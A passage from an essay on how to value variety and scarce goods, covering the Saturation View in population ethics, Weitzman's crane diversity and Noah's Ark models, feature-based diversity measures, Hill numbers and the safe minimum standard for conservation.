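In 1983, Hurka proposed an alternative, one of the "variable-value views", in which extra people matter more when there are few. Grill (2015) reports that Hurka's paper opens with the importance that Leibniz, Kant and Aquinas apparently attached to preserving animal species. Yew-Kwang Ng's 1989 version has the same form as the earlier violin formula, with average welfare in place of average quality.

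Blackorby and colleagues give an example of such a rule in which the multiplier is 1 for one person, 2 for two, 2.6 for three, and 3 for four or more. If we apply the rule to artworks, four different works of quality 9 are worth 27 in total, and so are four copies of one of them, because the multiplier depends only on the total number of works.

In a large world, even the sensitivity to numbers fades. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when enough lives are unaffected by the choice, average welfare and many variable-value rules behave like critical-level rules, with the critical level equal to the average welfare of those unaffected lives. Suppose a million others live at welfare 5. Adding a life at 9 raises the average by about 0.000004, and adding two raises it by almost exactly twice as much, so each new life in effect contributes its welfare minus 5.

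If an assessor put all of Earth's trillions of vertebrates into one variable-value formula, the last Javan rhino would count for about as much as any other animal with the same welfare. A rule that is sensitive to rarity has to count rhinos separately from sparrows. Deciding how separately to count Javan and Sumatran rhinos, or two neighbouring dialects, is harder and requires some measure of similarity.

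### How the Saturation View works

Forethought's Saturation View includes such a measure in its formula. MacAskill compares repeating an experience to making replicas of the *David* and to repeating an achievement, since reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. He adds that, on this view, people who think only welfare matters could say the original *David* was special because it made a new type of experience possible.

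The view scores a world in five steps.

1. Every type of experience has a place on a map. Its place depends on what the experience is like, for instance whether it is joyful or full of awe, visual or auditory, but not on how much welfare it contains.
2. The map has distances, so similar types are close together.
3. Each good experience adds *intensity*, in proportion to its welfare, at its own place and at places nearby. The intensities from different experiences add up.
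4. At each place, a function φ converts total intensity into value. It always rises, but by less and less (it is concave), and it never passes a certain limit (it is bounded).
5. The value of the world is the sum of φ over all the places on the map. Bad experiences have a matching calculation, and the view subtracts the result.

The Saturation View therefore still adds up value, but across places on a map of possible experiences rather than across people, as total welfare does. In the full version, the map is continuous, so the sum is an integral, and some regions can hold more value than others.

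MacAskill illustrates the view with a three-by-three map of cells. The eight outer cells are types of experience with substantial welfare. Each such experience divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally, so a corner type reaches four cells and an edge type reaches six. Intensity x in a cell is worth φ(x) = x/(x + 1), so the first unit is worth 0.5 and no amount is worth as much as 1.

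Suppose there are 24 units of welfare to distribute. If they all go to one edge type, six cells have an intensity of 4 each, and the world is worth 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. If each of the eight outer types gets 3 units instead, the spillovers give each corner cell an intensity of 1.75, each edge cell 3 and the centre 5. The world is then worth 4 × 0.636 + 4 × 0.75 + 0.833, or about 6.38.

| How the 24 units are distributed | Value |
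|---|---|
| All in one corner type | 3.43 |
| All in one edge type | 4.80 |
| 3 in each of the eight outer types | 6.38 |
| 12 in each of two opposite edge types | 6.40 |

No amount of welfare in one edge type could match the varied world, because six cells can never be worth more than 6. Just 12 units spread evenly over the eight types are worth 4.98, more than 24 units of a single type.

In the last row, two types surprisingly do slightly better than eight. Two types at opposite edges cover the map fairly evenly, whereas eight types concentrate a lot of intensity in the centre. So the model rewards coverage rather than the number of types.

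It also gives rare types extra weight. If 24 units of one edge type already exist, another 3 units of that type add 0.11, while 3 units of the opposite type add 1.05. It still gives no reason to destroy duplicates, because removing a good experience always lowers φ somewhere and never raises it elsewhere.

The central cell is for barely good experiences, which reach no other cell. However many there are, their total value is less than 1, so the model avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Paolo Lammens, commenting on the forum copy of Forethought's draft, calls this an "ad hoc mathematical patch" and asks why barely good lives shouldn't be at least as varied as excellent ones. MacAskill answers in part that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, don't seem to come in barely good forms. He also says that the map only has to represent variety *worth having*, and that our judgments about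 populations can help decide what that is. The second answer makes the view more flexible, but it also makes avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion less of an independent point in its favour.

### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

In an otherwise empty world, four units of one edge type are worth 2.4 and three units of the opposite type are worth 2. If 24 units of the first type already exist, the four units add only 0.14 and the three add 1.05, so the ranking reverses. Valuing variety makes this failure of separability unavoidable, and it leads to a standard objection. Jeff McMahan argued in 1981 that whether it is good to have a child should not depend on how well people lived in the distant past, and Parfit later used the ancient Egyptians as the example.

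Tarsney and colleagues don't think all such dependence is equally bad. Someone might reasonably think that a new person's life matters differently if they would be much worse off than others in their own community. The welfare of neighbours seems relevant to the decision in a way that the welfare of the ancient Egyptians does not. But being alive at the same time is not enough to make people relevant, since beings in a galaxy too far away to contact seem just as irrelevant.

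On the Saturation View, other lives affect how much value a life adds only if they are similar to it. If the reaches of two groups of experiences don't overlap, their combined value is exactly the sum of their separate values. The nine-cell model is too small to show this, because every outer type reaches the centre, but MacAskill imagines a real map with at least trillions of trillions of cells. Distant aliens would then make no difference to how much value our lives add unless their experiences were much like ours. If trillions of exact replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, MacAskill thinks it would be natural to prefer creating something new.

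Tobias Häberli's comment on the forum copy presses the objection in those cases. If enough similar lives exist elsewhere, a deep and happy life here adds almost nothing to the value of the world, although it is just as good for the person living it. We couldn't check whether such lives exist, because they may be too far away to observe. Häberli also notes that the Repugnant Conclusion relies on enormous populations, so a view designed to avoid it can't dismiss objections for relying on them too. The problem may be worse in an infinite and varied universe, because every region of the map could already be full. MacAskill accepts that we may live in such a universe. He leans towards measuring intensity with numbers that include infinitesimals, so that each good experience still improves the world by an infinitesimal amount.

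It makes sense for the value of a scarce good to depend partly on what else exists. The charitable fund's tapes seem less important when a university holds another 2,400 hours of the same language. But suppose the university's archive were in a distant galaxy that nobody on Earth could ever reach. Most people would probably want the fund to treat its tapes as if they were the last. If so, a second archive makes the first less important largely because people can use it instead, and a sum of welfare already takes that into account.

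The dependence is weaker on the version MacAskill favours, where the curve bends only when there are very many near-copies. One function he suggests is φ(x) = x/(1 + x^k)^(1/k), which stays closer to a straight line as k increases. With k at 10, when a place on the map is halfway to its limit, the next copy still adds about 99.9% as much value as the first, so the failure of separability is much less noticeable. But protecting the last Stradivarius requires a curve that bends early, which brings back more of the dependence that McMahan objected to.

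### Suffering that saturates

MacAskill considers the strongest argument against the view to be one about bad experiences. In the nine-cell model, the first 24 units of suffering of one edge type lower the value of the world by 4.8, but the next 24 lower it by only 0.53. A single unit of an entirely new pleasure adds 0.86. So adding 24 more units of suffering along with that one unit of pleasure would improve a world that already contains the first 24, even though the later victims suffer just as much as the earlier ones.

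MacAskill considers adding up suffering in full while letting only good experiences saturate. This would limit goodness but not badness, so a minuscule chance of enough suffering would outweigh a near-certainty of the best possible future, even if each life in the bad outcome were only slightly worse than nothing. He would rather let suffering saturate extremely slowly, so that the problem arises only with astronomical numbers of near-copies. He also argues that any theory that limits badness and ranks gambles by expected value will sometimes recommend adding great suffering.

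In replies to critics, Forethought offers a variant in which all suffering counts as a single type. This answers people who doubt that varied tortures are worse than identical ones. But if suffering still saturates, the variant seems to make the main problem worse, because pain of one sort would then make pain of every other sort matter less.

In Livermore's view, variety among good experiences adds value, but suffering counts the same whether it is common or rare. Critics of a similar view about individual lives have called this kind of asymmetry indefensible. Livermore answers that happiness and suffering are very different, so treating them unequally may need no more justification than treating them equally. A museum or conservation agency can more simply use a saturating curve for paintings or species and add up people's and animals' suffering in the ordinary way.

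### Who decides what is similar?

The score can depend heavily on how the map is drawn. Suppose listeners get 12 units of welfare from songs in each of two related languages. The nine-cell model values the songs at 4.8 if they all produce the same type of experience at the edge of the map, and at 6.4 if the two languages' songs belong on opposite edges. We can't determine which is correct from the listeners' welfare.

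Some comparisons are easy. Livermore points out that a horse's experience is presumably more like a cat's than an octopus's, and that two American students are more like each other than either is like a Sumerian farmer of 2500 BCE. Such rough judgments may be enough for choosing between very different options, but they would not determine how far apart the two languages are. MacAskill leaves open whether distance on the map could ever be based on an independent notion of similarity. If it can't, and people place two things far apart because they would hate to lose either, the formula will just express that judgment as a number.

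Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the idea of a fixed map. It argues that people find out what is worth caring about by living, and that nobody can write this knowledge down in advance and compute with it. If that is right, no planner could list undiscovered types of experience. A formula could still help compare things we already know, such as two existing languages, but it might badly underestimate what people would lose by closing off unexplored ways of life.

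Assessors also have to decide whether to map experiences or whole lives. Suppose three people each have three experiences. In one world, everybody has X, then Y, then Z. In another, one person has X, Y, Z, a second has X, Y, Y and a third has X, Z, Z. Each experience occurs three times in both worlds, so mapping experiences gives both the same score. Mapping whole lives gives the second world a higher score, because no two lives in it are alike. Livermore leans towards whole lives, because it is hard to separate one experience from the rest of the life it belongs to.

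MacAskill leans towards mapping experiences rather than lives, mainly because a map of lives would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones. In Livermore's stark version of this problem, a medicine can save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform one. Diversity is a reason to save the small group, but Livermore suggests that equal respect for people may outweigh it. The formula would then need a separate rule to protect people from its results. Switching to experiences reduces the problem but may not remove it, since people with unusual lives presumably have some unusual experiences.

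### Better for whom?

Many people doubt that variety is good in itself. Lammens suspects, as Heathwood did about varied lives, that sameness seems bad only because it is boring. We can't help imagining that we would be bored in a world of identical lives, even when told that everyone there is just as well off.

MacAskill answers by asking you to choose between two extremely long lives. In one, you repeat the best possible moment forever and are guaranteed never to be bored. In the other, you have many different moments that are almost as good. He expects most people to choose the variety. Lammens replies that nobody can really imagine never being bored, so the choice proves little. Another commenter, JKM, asks whether anyone would want to alternate the worst possible torture with a slightly milder one for the sake of variety. Hardly anyone would, which suggests that variety, if it matters,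 matters only among good things.

Even if variety makes a single life better, the same may not hold across many lives, because a person who chooses a varied life gets to live all of it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from a world of identical best lives to a varied one makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that the boundaries between people may not matter so much morally, and that if they don't, we should choose for everyone as we would for one long life. That is a large claim to accept for the sake of variety, and people who reject it can fairly say that no one enjoys the variety of the world as a whole.

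MacAskill's other reply to Thornley, which is more useful to someone who cares about scarce goods, is that a strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge beyond what people gain from them. So anyone who thinks it would be good for the fund's tapes to survive even if nobody ever played them already accepts that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone.

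The Saturation View would not give them what they want, however, because its map contains only experiences or other things with a level of welfare. Tapes that nobody plays add nothing to it. Livermore's view has the same limit and protects a rare plant only if it affects what people or animals experience. To value the tapes or the plant for their own sake, an assessor would have to put the recordings and species themselves on the map. The same kind of function would work, but a recording has no welfare, so the assessor would first have to decide how much intensity each one contributes.

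## How can the value of diversity be written into an objective?

Some formulas from economics and ecology measure how much variety a collection of species or objects contains. Unlike the Saturation View, these formulas do not depend on how well anyone's life goes. Whether variety has final value is a separate question, but anyone who thinks it does will need a measure of it.

### Counting features instead of items

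Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, score a collection by the features of its members. Each feature, such as being a mammal, has a weight, λ, which represents how much it matters that something with that feature exists. The value of a collection S is then:

v(S) = the sum of λ over every feature that at least one member of S has

Each feature counts once, however many members of the set have it. In one example, whales and sharks have no features in common, so the pair is worth the sum of their separate values. Whales and rhinos are both mammals, so that pair is worth less than the sum of their separate values. The difference is the weight given to being a mammal, which the sum would count twice.

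Suppose A and B share a feature worth 6, and each also has a unique feature worth 1. C has a single feature worth 5.

| What survives | Value by features | Separate values added up |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 13 | 19 |
| A and B | 8 | 14 |
| A and C | 12 | 12 |
| A alone | 7 | 7 |
| C alone | 5 | 5 |

Under the feature rule, losing A reduces total value by 1 if B survives, because B still has the shared feature, but by 7 if B is already gone. A sum of separate item values leaves out this difference because it gives A the same value whatever happens to B. If only two of the three items can survive, the sum favours A and B, which is the wrong choice for anyone who cares about variety. The feature rule favours C and either A or B.

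The feature rule is still a sum, and it needs no bonus for rarity. It is not separable across items, but it is separable across features, because the amount a feature adds doesn't depend on which other features exist. It also avoids Bradford's problem about destroying duplicates, because no weight is negative and so removing an item can never raise the total.

However, the rule doesn't count individuals. If we ignore the small differences between animals, 60 Javan rhinos have the same features as 6,000, so the two populations get the same score. Under this rule, a small population matters only because it is more likely to die out. An assessor can include that risk by multiplying each weight by the probability that something with the feature survives. Saving A then adds 1 + 6 × (the probability that B dies out). If that probability is 50%, saving A adds 4, which is less than the 5 that C would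 add. If it is 80%, saving A adds 5.8, which is more.

Nehring and Puppe describe a similar choice between saving a rhino species and saving a species that lives in only one place and has many fairly distant relatives. At first, saving the second species preserves more diversity, because the other rhino species still have most of what is special about rhinos. But all rhino species are endangered, so the saved one becomes more likely over time to be the last. A society should therefore save the rhino if it gives enough weight to the distant future, and the other species if it discounts the future heavily.

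### From distances to a family tree

A list of features can become very long. With 15 species, there are 32,767 groups that might share a feature, and each group needs a weight. Comparing the species two at a time takes only 105 distances.

*On Diversity*, by the economist Martin Weitzman, showed how to build a measure of diversity from such distances. *What to Preserve?* (Weitzman 1993) applied it to the world's 15 species of crane. The distances came from experiments that joined strands of DNA from two species and slowly heated them. The more the strands differ, the lower the temperature at which they separate. Weitzman used the drop in this temperature, in hundredths of a degree, as the distance.

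One could add species to a list one by one, each time adding the distance to the nearest relative already on the list. But the total can depend on the order. Weitzman's function in effect tries every order and takes the largest total:

V(S) = the largest value of V(S without i) + d(i, S without i), over all members i of S

Here d(i, S without i) is the distance from species i to its closest relative among the others. A single crane species starts with a value of 680, roughly the distance from cranes to their nearest relative outside the family.

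For example, the black crowned crane and the grey crowned crane are 86 apart. The sandhill crane is 384 from the black crowned and 392 from the grey crowned. The largest total for the three is 680 + 392 + 86 = 1,158. Losing the black crowned crane reduces this total by only 86, because the grey crowned crane is so similar, but losing both crowned cranes reduces it by 478.

Weitzman proved that the function also produces a family tree, and that the diversity of a set equals the total length of the tree's branches. Biologists often start from the tree instead. In 1992, Daniel Faith introduced phylogenetic diversity, the total length of the branches that connect the surviving species to the root (Hartmann and Steel, *Maximizing Phylogenetic Diversity in Biodiversity Conservation*, 2006).

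Each branch works like a feature shared by all the species descended from it. On a tree of A, B and C, A and B share a branch of length 6 that forks into two twigs of length 1 each, and C has its own branch of length 5. The shared branch survives as long as either A or B does. If A and B each have an independent 90% chance of surviving, the shared branch has a 99% chance and contributes 0.99 × 6 = 5.94 to expected diversity.

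### Which crane should come first?

Weitzman asked crane specialists how likely each species was to disappear from the wild within 50 years. The answers, which he called "best guesses", ranged from 1% for the sandhill crane to 35% for the Siberian and whooping cranes. He then used a computer to work through all 32,768 combinations of survival and extinction, treating the risks as independent and discounting future diversity by 2.5% a year.

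The table shows the results for five species. The third column compares the gains from cutting each species' extinction risk by the same small number of percentage points. The last column compares the gains from cutting each risk by the same proportion, such as a tenth. Weitzman scaled each measure to add up to 100 across all 15 species.

| Crane | Risk of extinction | Gain from an equal cut in points | Gain from an equal proportional cut |
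|---|---|---|---|
| Grey crowned | 6% | 14.1 | 5.8 |
| Sandhill | 1% | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Siberian | 35% | 10.3 | 24.6 |
| Black crowned | 19% | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Whooping | 35% | 4.5 | 10.7 |

The whooping crane, a famous symbol of American conservation, does badly in the third column because it has four close relatives, including the very secure Eurasian crane. The sandhill crane does well, although it is the safest species of all, because it has no close relatives that would preserve some of its traits if it died out.

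The strangest result is that protecting the grey crowned crane does more for diversity than protecting the black crowned crane, which is three times as likely to die out. Suppose we could take one percentage point of survival probability from the black crowned crane and give it to the grey. The average number of surviving species would stay at 1.75, but the chance of losing both would fall from 0.19 × 0.06, or 1.14%, to 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. Losing both would be much worse than losing one, because their ancestors split from those of all other cranes long ago.

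When two species share most of what is valuable about them, it is better under the formula to make one of them very safe. This conflicts with the idea that the most endangered things should come first. Weitzman took the result as a warning against waiting until a species is nearly extinct and then trying to save it at almost any cost, a policy he associated with the US Endangered Species Act.

The result assumes, however, that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point costs the same for every species. Weitzman thought it might well be cheaper to reduce a high risk by one point than a low one. If it costs the same to cut any species' risk by a tenth of its current level, the last column gives the right ranking. The black crowned crane then comes ahead of the grey, and the Siberian crane comes first by a wide margin because it is both endangered and unlike the others.

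### Noah's Ark

Weitzman's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998) added costs to the calculation. The ark has limited room, and boarding it improves a species' chance of survival. Passages quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) compare species to libraries and their genes to books, some of which are in more than one library. If the aim is to save as many different books as possible, the objective is the feature rule with a weight of 1 for each book.

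The post gives an example in which one species has a 99% chance of survival, another has a 1% chance, and the same money could raise either chance by one percentage point. Suppose each species is a library with 50 books of its own, and both have copies of another 100. An extra point for the safer library saves 0.01 × 50 unique books and 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 shared ones, or 1.49 books on average. An extra point for the riskier library saves only 0.51, since the shared books will almost certainly survive in the safer one anyway.

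Weitzman proved that the best policy is always "extreme", meaning that Noah fully protects some species, partly protects at most one, and gives the rest the minimum protection. The library example shows why. If each library has a 50% chance of surviving, 125 different books survive on average. If one library is certain to survive and the other is certain to burn, 150 do.

This result also depends on costs. Courtois, Figuières and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, follow Weitzman in assuming that each extra point of survival probability costs the same. The published version cites evidence that the cost of protecting threatened Australian birds rises as their extinction risk approaches zero. Courtois and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy may then no longer be extreme. It could be better to give several species some protection than to spend heavily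 on the last few points for one.

Noah would rather have a list than a computer model, so Weitzman derived a score for each species:

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is the species' distinctiveness, U is its value to people apart from its contribution to diversity, ΔP is the rise in its chance of survival if it boards, and C is the cost. Noah boards the species with the highest R, then the next highest, until he runs out of room.

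Suppose an obscure lizard with no close relatives has a D of 40 and a U of 5. A £2 million project would raise its chance of survival by 20 percentage points, so its R is 45 × 0.2 / 2 = 4.5. A popular bear has a D of 10 and a U of 50, and a £3 million project would raise its chance of survival by 10 points, so its R is 60 × 0.1 / 3 = 2. The lizard gets priority even though the bear is more valuable overall, because each pound raises the lizard's chance of survival by more.

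A sum of welfare could supply much of U, while D could represent final value. Adding them requires a common unit, and the formula doesn't include a rate for converting distinctiveness into welfare. Metrick and Weitzman (1998), in *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation*, described the core issue in the field as "the fuzziness of the objective function".

The ranking is also only an approximation, because it measures distinctiveness before anything has boarded. Suppose A, B and C will all die out without help, cost the same to protect and have no other value to people. Their scores for D are 7, 7 and 5, so the ranking puts A and B on the ark. This is the best choice if boarding gives each species only a 10% chance of survival, since A and B add 1.34 to expected diversity and A and C add 1.2. But if boarding guarantees survival, A and C are the better choice, because they add 12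 and A and B add 8. The ranking picks the right pair here as long as boarding gives each species less than a one-in-three chance of survival.

### When species depend on each other

Weitzman's ranking does not account for interactions between species. Courtois and colleagues therefore think it suits zoos and gene banks better than wild habitats, where protecting one species can help or harm another.

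Their model makes each species' chance of survival depend partly on the others'. Suppose a predator has a combined D and U of 12, its prey has 10, and the same money would raise either one's chance of survival by the same amount. The ordinary ranking puts the predator first. But suppose each extra point in the prey's chance of survival adds half a point to the predator's, because the predator eats the prey, and each extra point in the predator's chance takes a fifth of a point from the prey's. When these effects and the feedback between them are included, a point of direct protection is worth about 14.5 for the prey and 9.1 for the predator, so Noah should protect the prey first.

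Write r₁₂ for the effect of the prey's survival on the predator's, and r₂₁ for the effect of the predator's on the prey's. If the predator's own value is k times the prey's, and k is more than 1, the order reverses when

k < (1 − r₂₁) / (1 − r₁₂)

In the example, this limit is 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4, so the predator comes first only if its own value is more than 2.4 times the prey's. Similar reversals can occur between a plant and its pollinator, or between species that compete for the same food.

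The corrected ranking needs an estimate for each effect of one species on another, which means up to 210 estimates for 15 species. It also assumes that these effects are linear, so that the first point of survival for the prey helps the predator as much as the fiftieth. Even rough estimates would be better than assuming no effects when one species plainly eats another.

### Finding the best ark-load

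Noah could calculate the expected diversity of every possible ark-load instead of using a ranking. With 15 species there are at most 32,768 loads, but each additional species doubles the number, and with 60 there are more than a billion billion. Hartmann and Steel say this approach becomes impractical beyond a few dozen species.

A natural shortcut is to board the species that adds the most, recalculate, and repeat. This would correct the mistake with A, B and C, because B adds only 1 once A is safe. Hartmann and Steel prove that the shortcut finds the best answer when all species cost the same and boarding cuts each one's extinction risk by the same proportion. It can fail otherwise. In one of their examples, the best single species to protect is x, but the best pair is y and z. Protecting x guarantees the survival of a long branch that all three share. Protecting y and z also makes that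 branch much safer, and saves more of what is unique to each.

Komusiewicz and Schestag (2026) explain in *A multivariate complexity analysis of the Generalized Noah's Ark Problem* that finding the exact best answer is NP-hard once some species cost more to protect than others, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. One simple version of the problem is the same as packing a bag with the most valuable items under a weight limit, which is a standard hard problem. Komusiewicz and Schestag show that the calculation is manageable when there are only a few different costs and survival probabilities.

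Conservation agencies could often meet that condition by sorting projects into a few bands of cost and risk. Their estimates are too uncertain to justify much more precision anyway. A selection within 1% of the best would be good enough if the extinction risks could easily be wrong by half.

### What agencies use

According to Marginal Revolution, Weitzman's rule has been used only occasionally. Courtois and colleagues report that some applications have changed how conservation money is allocated, for instance in New Zealand. Hartmann and Steel mention studies that applied the framework to cattle breeds. The framework suits breeds quite well because farmers can keep them apart and predation between breeds is not much of a concern.

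An official US priority list uses some of the same information but combines it differently. Since 1983 the Fish and Wildlife Service has given each listed species a priority number from 1 to 18. Moore, Stokes and colleagues explain in *Noah's Ark in a Warming World* that the number depends first on how threatened the species is, then on its potential for recovery, and last on its distinctiveness. Distinctiveness therefore only breaks ties, and a highly threatened subspecies always ranks above a moderately threatened species that is the only one of its genus, however much more the second would add to diversity. In Weitzman's formula, by contrast, a large enough D could make up for a smaller ΔP.

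Actual spending also follows other priorities. From 1993 to 2016, Chinook salmon and steelhead received about 32% of the federal and state money that Moore and colleagues tracked. Both fish have commercial and recreational value, which belongs in U. The typical listed vertebrate received roughly ten times as much a year as the typical plant or invertebrate. This gap could reflect public affection for vertebrates, but it would be hard to defend as a way of maximizing diversity.

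### Hill numbers

The feature rule and Weitzman's function both ask what exists, not how common it is. Ecologists often want to know both. Hill numbers, named after the author of a 1973 paper, combine the number of species with how evenly individuals are spread among them. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the species' shares of all individuals, the Hill number is:

H = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q))

Choosing a Hill number, H, means picking q, which sets how much rare species count. At q = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so ecologists use the value H approaches as q nears 1. When n species are equally common, H is n for every q, which is why people call it the effective number of species.

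A Hill number is also an average of rarity, if we measure a species' rarity as 1 divided by its share. Suppose one species makes up 98% of the animals in a wood and two others make up 1% each. The common species has a rarity of about 1.02, and the other two each have a rarity of 100. The Hill number averages these figures across all the animals, and q determines the type of average. At q = 0 it is the ordinary mean, 0.98 × 1.02 + 0.02 × 100 = 3. At higher values of q, the two high figures have less influence on the average.

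| q | Type of average | Hill number | If one rare species dies out | If the common species shrinks to match the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | Geometric | 1.12 | 1.06 | 3 |
| 2 | Harmonic | 1.04 | 1.02 | 3 |

At q = 0, the Hill number is the number of species, so losing one of the rare ones reduces it by a third. At q = 2, the same loss reduces it by only 2%, because the Hill number is then 1 divided by the probability that two animals picked at random belong to the same species. That probability is about 96% here, and losing a rare species hardly changes it.

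The last column shows why Hill numbers make poor objectives. Suppose the wood has 980 animals of the common species and 10 of each of the others. Killing 970 of the common animals would raise the Hill number from 1.12 to 3 at q = 1, although the wood would have gained nothing. For any q above zero, maximizing the Hill number can give a reason to destroy common things, the kind of reason Bradford finds implausible. Hill numbers may describe how a wood is changing, but managers shouldn't maximize them without also counting the losses.

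Nehring and Puppe also object that nobody has given a convincing account of what q represents, so there is no principled way to choose it. They add that the formula treats any two species as completely different, so a wood with equal numbers of three beetle species scores the same as one with equal numbers of a beetle, an owl and an oak species.

They suggest replacing q with k, the number of animals a tourist sees, which is easier to interpret. Each animal is picked at random from the wood, and the wood's score is the expected diversity of what the tourist sees. If every species counts as 1, a tourist who sees 10 animals will see about 1.19 species on average, and one who sees 100 will see about 2.27. Rare species count for more as k rises. The method also works with weighted features, so it can count an owl and a beetle as more different from each other than two beetles are. But the score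 still rewards evenness, so it would be higher after the cull.

### Who chooses the features and distances?

The feature rule's recommendations depend on the weights given to features, and the rule doesn't determine which weights are right. In the earlier example, someone who can save only one item should save A or B, which are worth 7 each, rather than C, which is worth 5. If the feature that A and B share were worth 3 instead of 6, A and B would be worth 4 each, and the person should save C.

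Weitzman anticipated similar complaints about his genetic distances and replied that critics should propose better distances, which he could then put through the same formula. If people can't say how different two species are, he argued, they have little hope of measuring the diversity of a larger group. That is a fair reply to critics who want some measure of diversity but dislike this one. It doesn't show that differences in DNA match what people value about cranes, and Weitzman called it controversial to treat the distances as a guide to differences in appearance and behaviour.

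Distances can also mislead when similarities don't fit a tree. Whales and rhinos are both mammals, but whales and sharks both live in the sea, so no single tree can represent both similarities. Nehring and Puppe show that, within their framework, the simplest version of Weitzman's method is correct exactly when, for any two features that overlap, one fits entirely inside the other, as "mammal" fits inside "vertebrate".

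For other data, Weitzman's more general function can give a result that Nehring and Puppe call counterintuitive, in which an item adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. The crane distances contain an example. The whooping crane is 29 from the Eurasian crane, so adding it to the Eurasian crane alone adds 29. If the Siberian crane is also there, adding the whooping crane adds 74, because the Siberian crane is 166 from the whooping crane but only 121 from the Eurasian, and the function uses the larger distance. If the three species fitted on a tree with equal rates of genetic change, these two distances would be equal and the whooping crane would add 29 in both cases.

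That is a serious defect in a measure meant to capture scarcity, because it can assign a thing more value when there are more alternatives to it. The feature rule can't do this, because each new item adds only the features that were missing, and a larger collection has every feature found in any smaller part of it.

Even perfectly accurate distances can leave out something important. A museum classifies its pots by whether they are glazed, painted, handled or lidded. It already has a plain pot, a pot with a handle and a lid, and a glazed pot with a handle. It can buy either a painted pot with a handle or a glazed pot with a lid. Whichever it chooses, any two pots in the collection will differ in exactly two of the four respects. A measure that uses only distances therefore can't tell the two purchases apart. But only the first would give the museum a painted pot. (The pots are a version of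 an abstract example that Nehring and Puppe give.)

### Languages and works of art

In *The Measurement of Diversity*, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2001) mention that people discuss the diversity of languages and cultures as well as species. They work out which axioms lead to Weitzman's ranking, but don't test that ranking on languages or cultures.

Languages are the more promising case, because they also have family trees. Basque has no known living relatives, so losing it would remove a whole branch, while losing a dialect with many close relatives would remove only a short twig. But languages also borrow from their neighbours, and a family tree doesn't show this. English, for example, is on the Germanic branch but took a large part of its vocabulary from French. A list of features could include both inherited and borrowed similarities, though linguists would have to agree on the features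 and their weights.

Works of art are harder to value this way. If only visible features count, a perfect copy of the Sistine Chapel ceiling has every feature of the original, so no value is lost if the original is destroyed. An assessor could add "painted by Michelangelo" to the list. But each feature counts only once, so the ceiling's authorship would add nothing to the loss as long as another Michelangelo survived. Someone who thinks each Michelangelo is irreplaceable would have to give each one's history its own weight, and give a dented penny's history a weight of zero. The formula can include these weights, but the assessor has to choose them without its help.

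The comparison with libraries has a similar limit. *The Alexandrian Library of Life* (Sayre, 2017) criticises the popular comparison between mass extinction and the burning of the library at Alexandria, partly because people can't archive or copy living species as they can texts. Sayre suggests that species may be more like manuscripts than printed books. In Weitzman's model, a gene that survives in one species makes up completely for its loss from another, just as one copy of a printed book replaces another. But a manuscript may matter for more than its words, and a gene that two crane species share may do something different in each.

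The feature rule can be useful when the weights are reasonable, as the charitable fund's tapes show. The fund gave the 100 hours a final value of 2,000 when no other recordings existed. Suppose 1,500 of that was for the sounds, grammar and vocabulary of the language, and 500 was for songs and stories that only these tapes contain. If a university already has recordings that preserve the language itself, restoring the tapes adds only 500 units of final value and 500 units of welfare. With an 80% chance of success, the expected value is 800, which is less than the 1,800 from the hearing aids.

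The square-root curve led to a similar result, but it depended only on the number of hours. Suppose the university's 2,400 hours are all weather forecasts, and the fund thinks the songs and stories account for 1,800 of the 2,000. The expected value of restoration is then 0.8 × 2,300 = 1,840, so restoring the tapes is narrowly the better choice even though plenty of the language is already recorded. The fund can't divide up the 2,000 sensibly without knowing what is on the tapes.

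## When should a scarce good be protected by a limit instead of a weight?

All the rules for valuing variety need an estimate of what would be lost, and for the last of a kind that estimate is often little better than a guess. A planner can instead set a lower limit for the scarce good, rule out every option that would take it below that limit, and pick whichever remaining option produces the most welfare.

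Suppose a council owns 100 hectares of marsh that it could drain for farming. F hectares of farmland produce 20√F units of welfare, and nobody knows what the marsh is worth. With no limit, the council drains everything and gets 200 units. If it must keep 36 hectares of marsh, it farms 64 and gets 160.

The council didn't have to value the marsh to set the limit, but keeping to it means giving up 40 units in total, including about 1.25 for the last hectare protected. Economists call the 1.25 the shadow price of the limit. A council that keeps 36 hectares but not a 37th is acting as if another hectare of marsh were worth less than about 1.25 units. Defra's *ENCA guidance*, the UK environment department's advice on valuing nature, makes a similar point about budgets. An authority that declines to spend £2 million on cleaner water has implicitly judged that the improvement is worth less than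 £2 million, or less than the money could achieve elsewhere.

### The safe minimum standard

The economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup introduced the best-known limit of this kind in the 1950s. He noticed that some renewable resources have a critical zone. A large herd can recover from a bad year, but once there are too few animals or too little habitat, recovery becomes impossible or extremely expensive. His *safe minimum standard* was to keep the resource out of that zone.

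Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, developed this into the rule that public decisions should avoid extinction "unless the social costs are unacceptably large". The exception makes the rule more practical, but the rule doesn't define "unacceptably large". Bishop regarded that as a question of fairness between generations, about how much people today should give up so that later people inherit more species.

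Bishop's approach drew on game theory. Society plays against nature and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But Ready and Bishop (1991) found that two equally plausible games give opposite answers. For example, suppose preserving a plant costs 10 units and an epidemic costs 100 if there is no cure.

| What is uncertain | Worst loss if the plant is preserved | Worst loss if it dies out |
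|---|---|---|
| The plant contains a cure, but the epidemic may never come | 10 | 100 |
| The epidemic will come, but the plant may not contain a cure | 110 | 100 |

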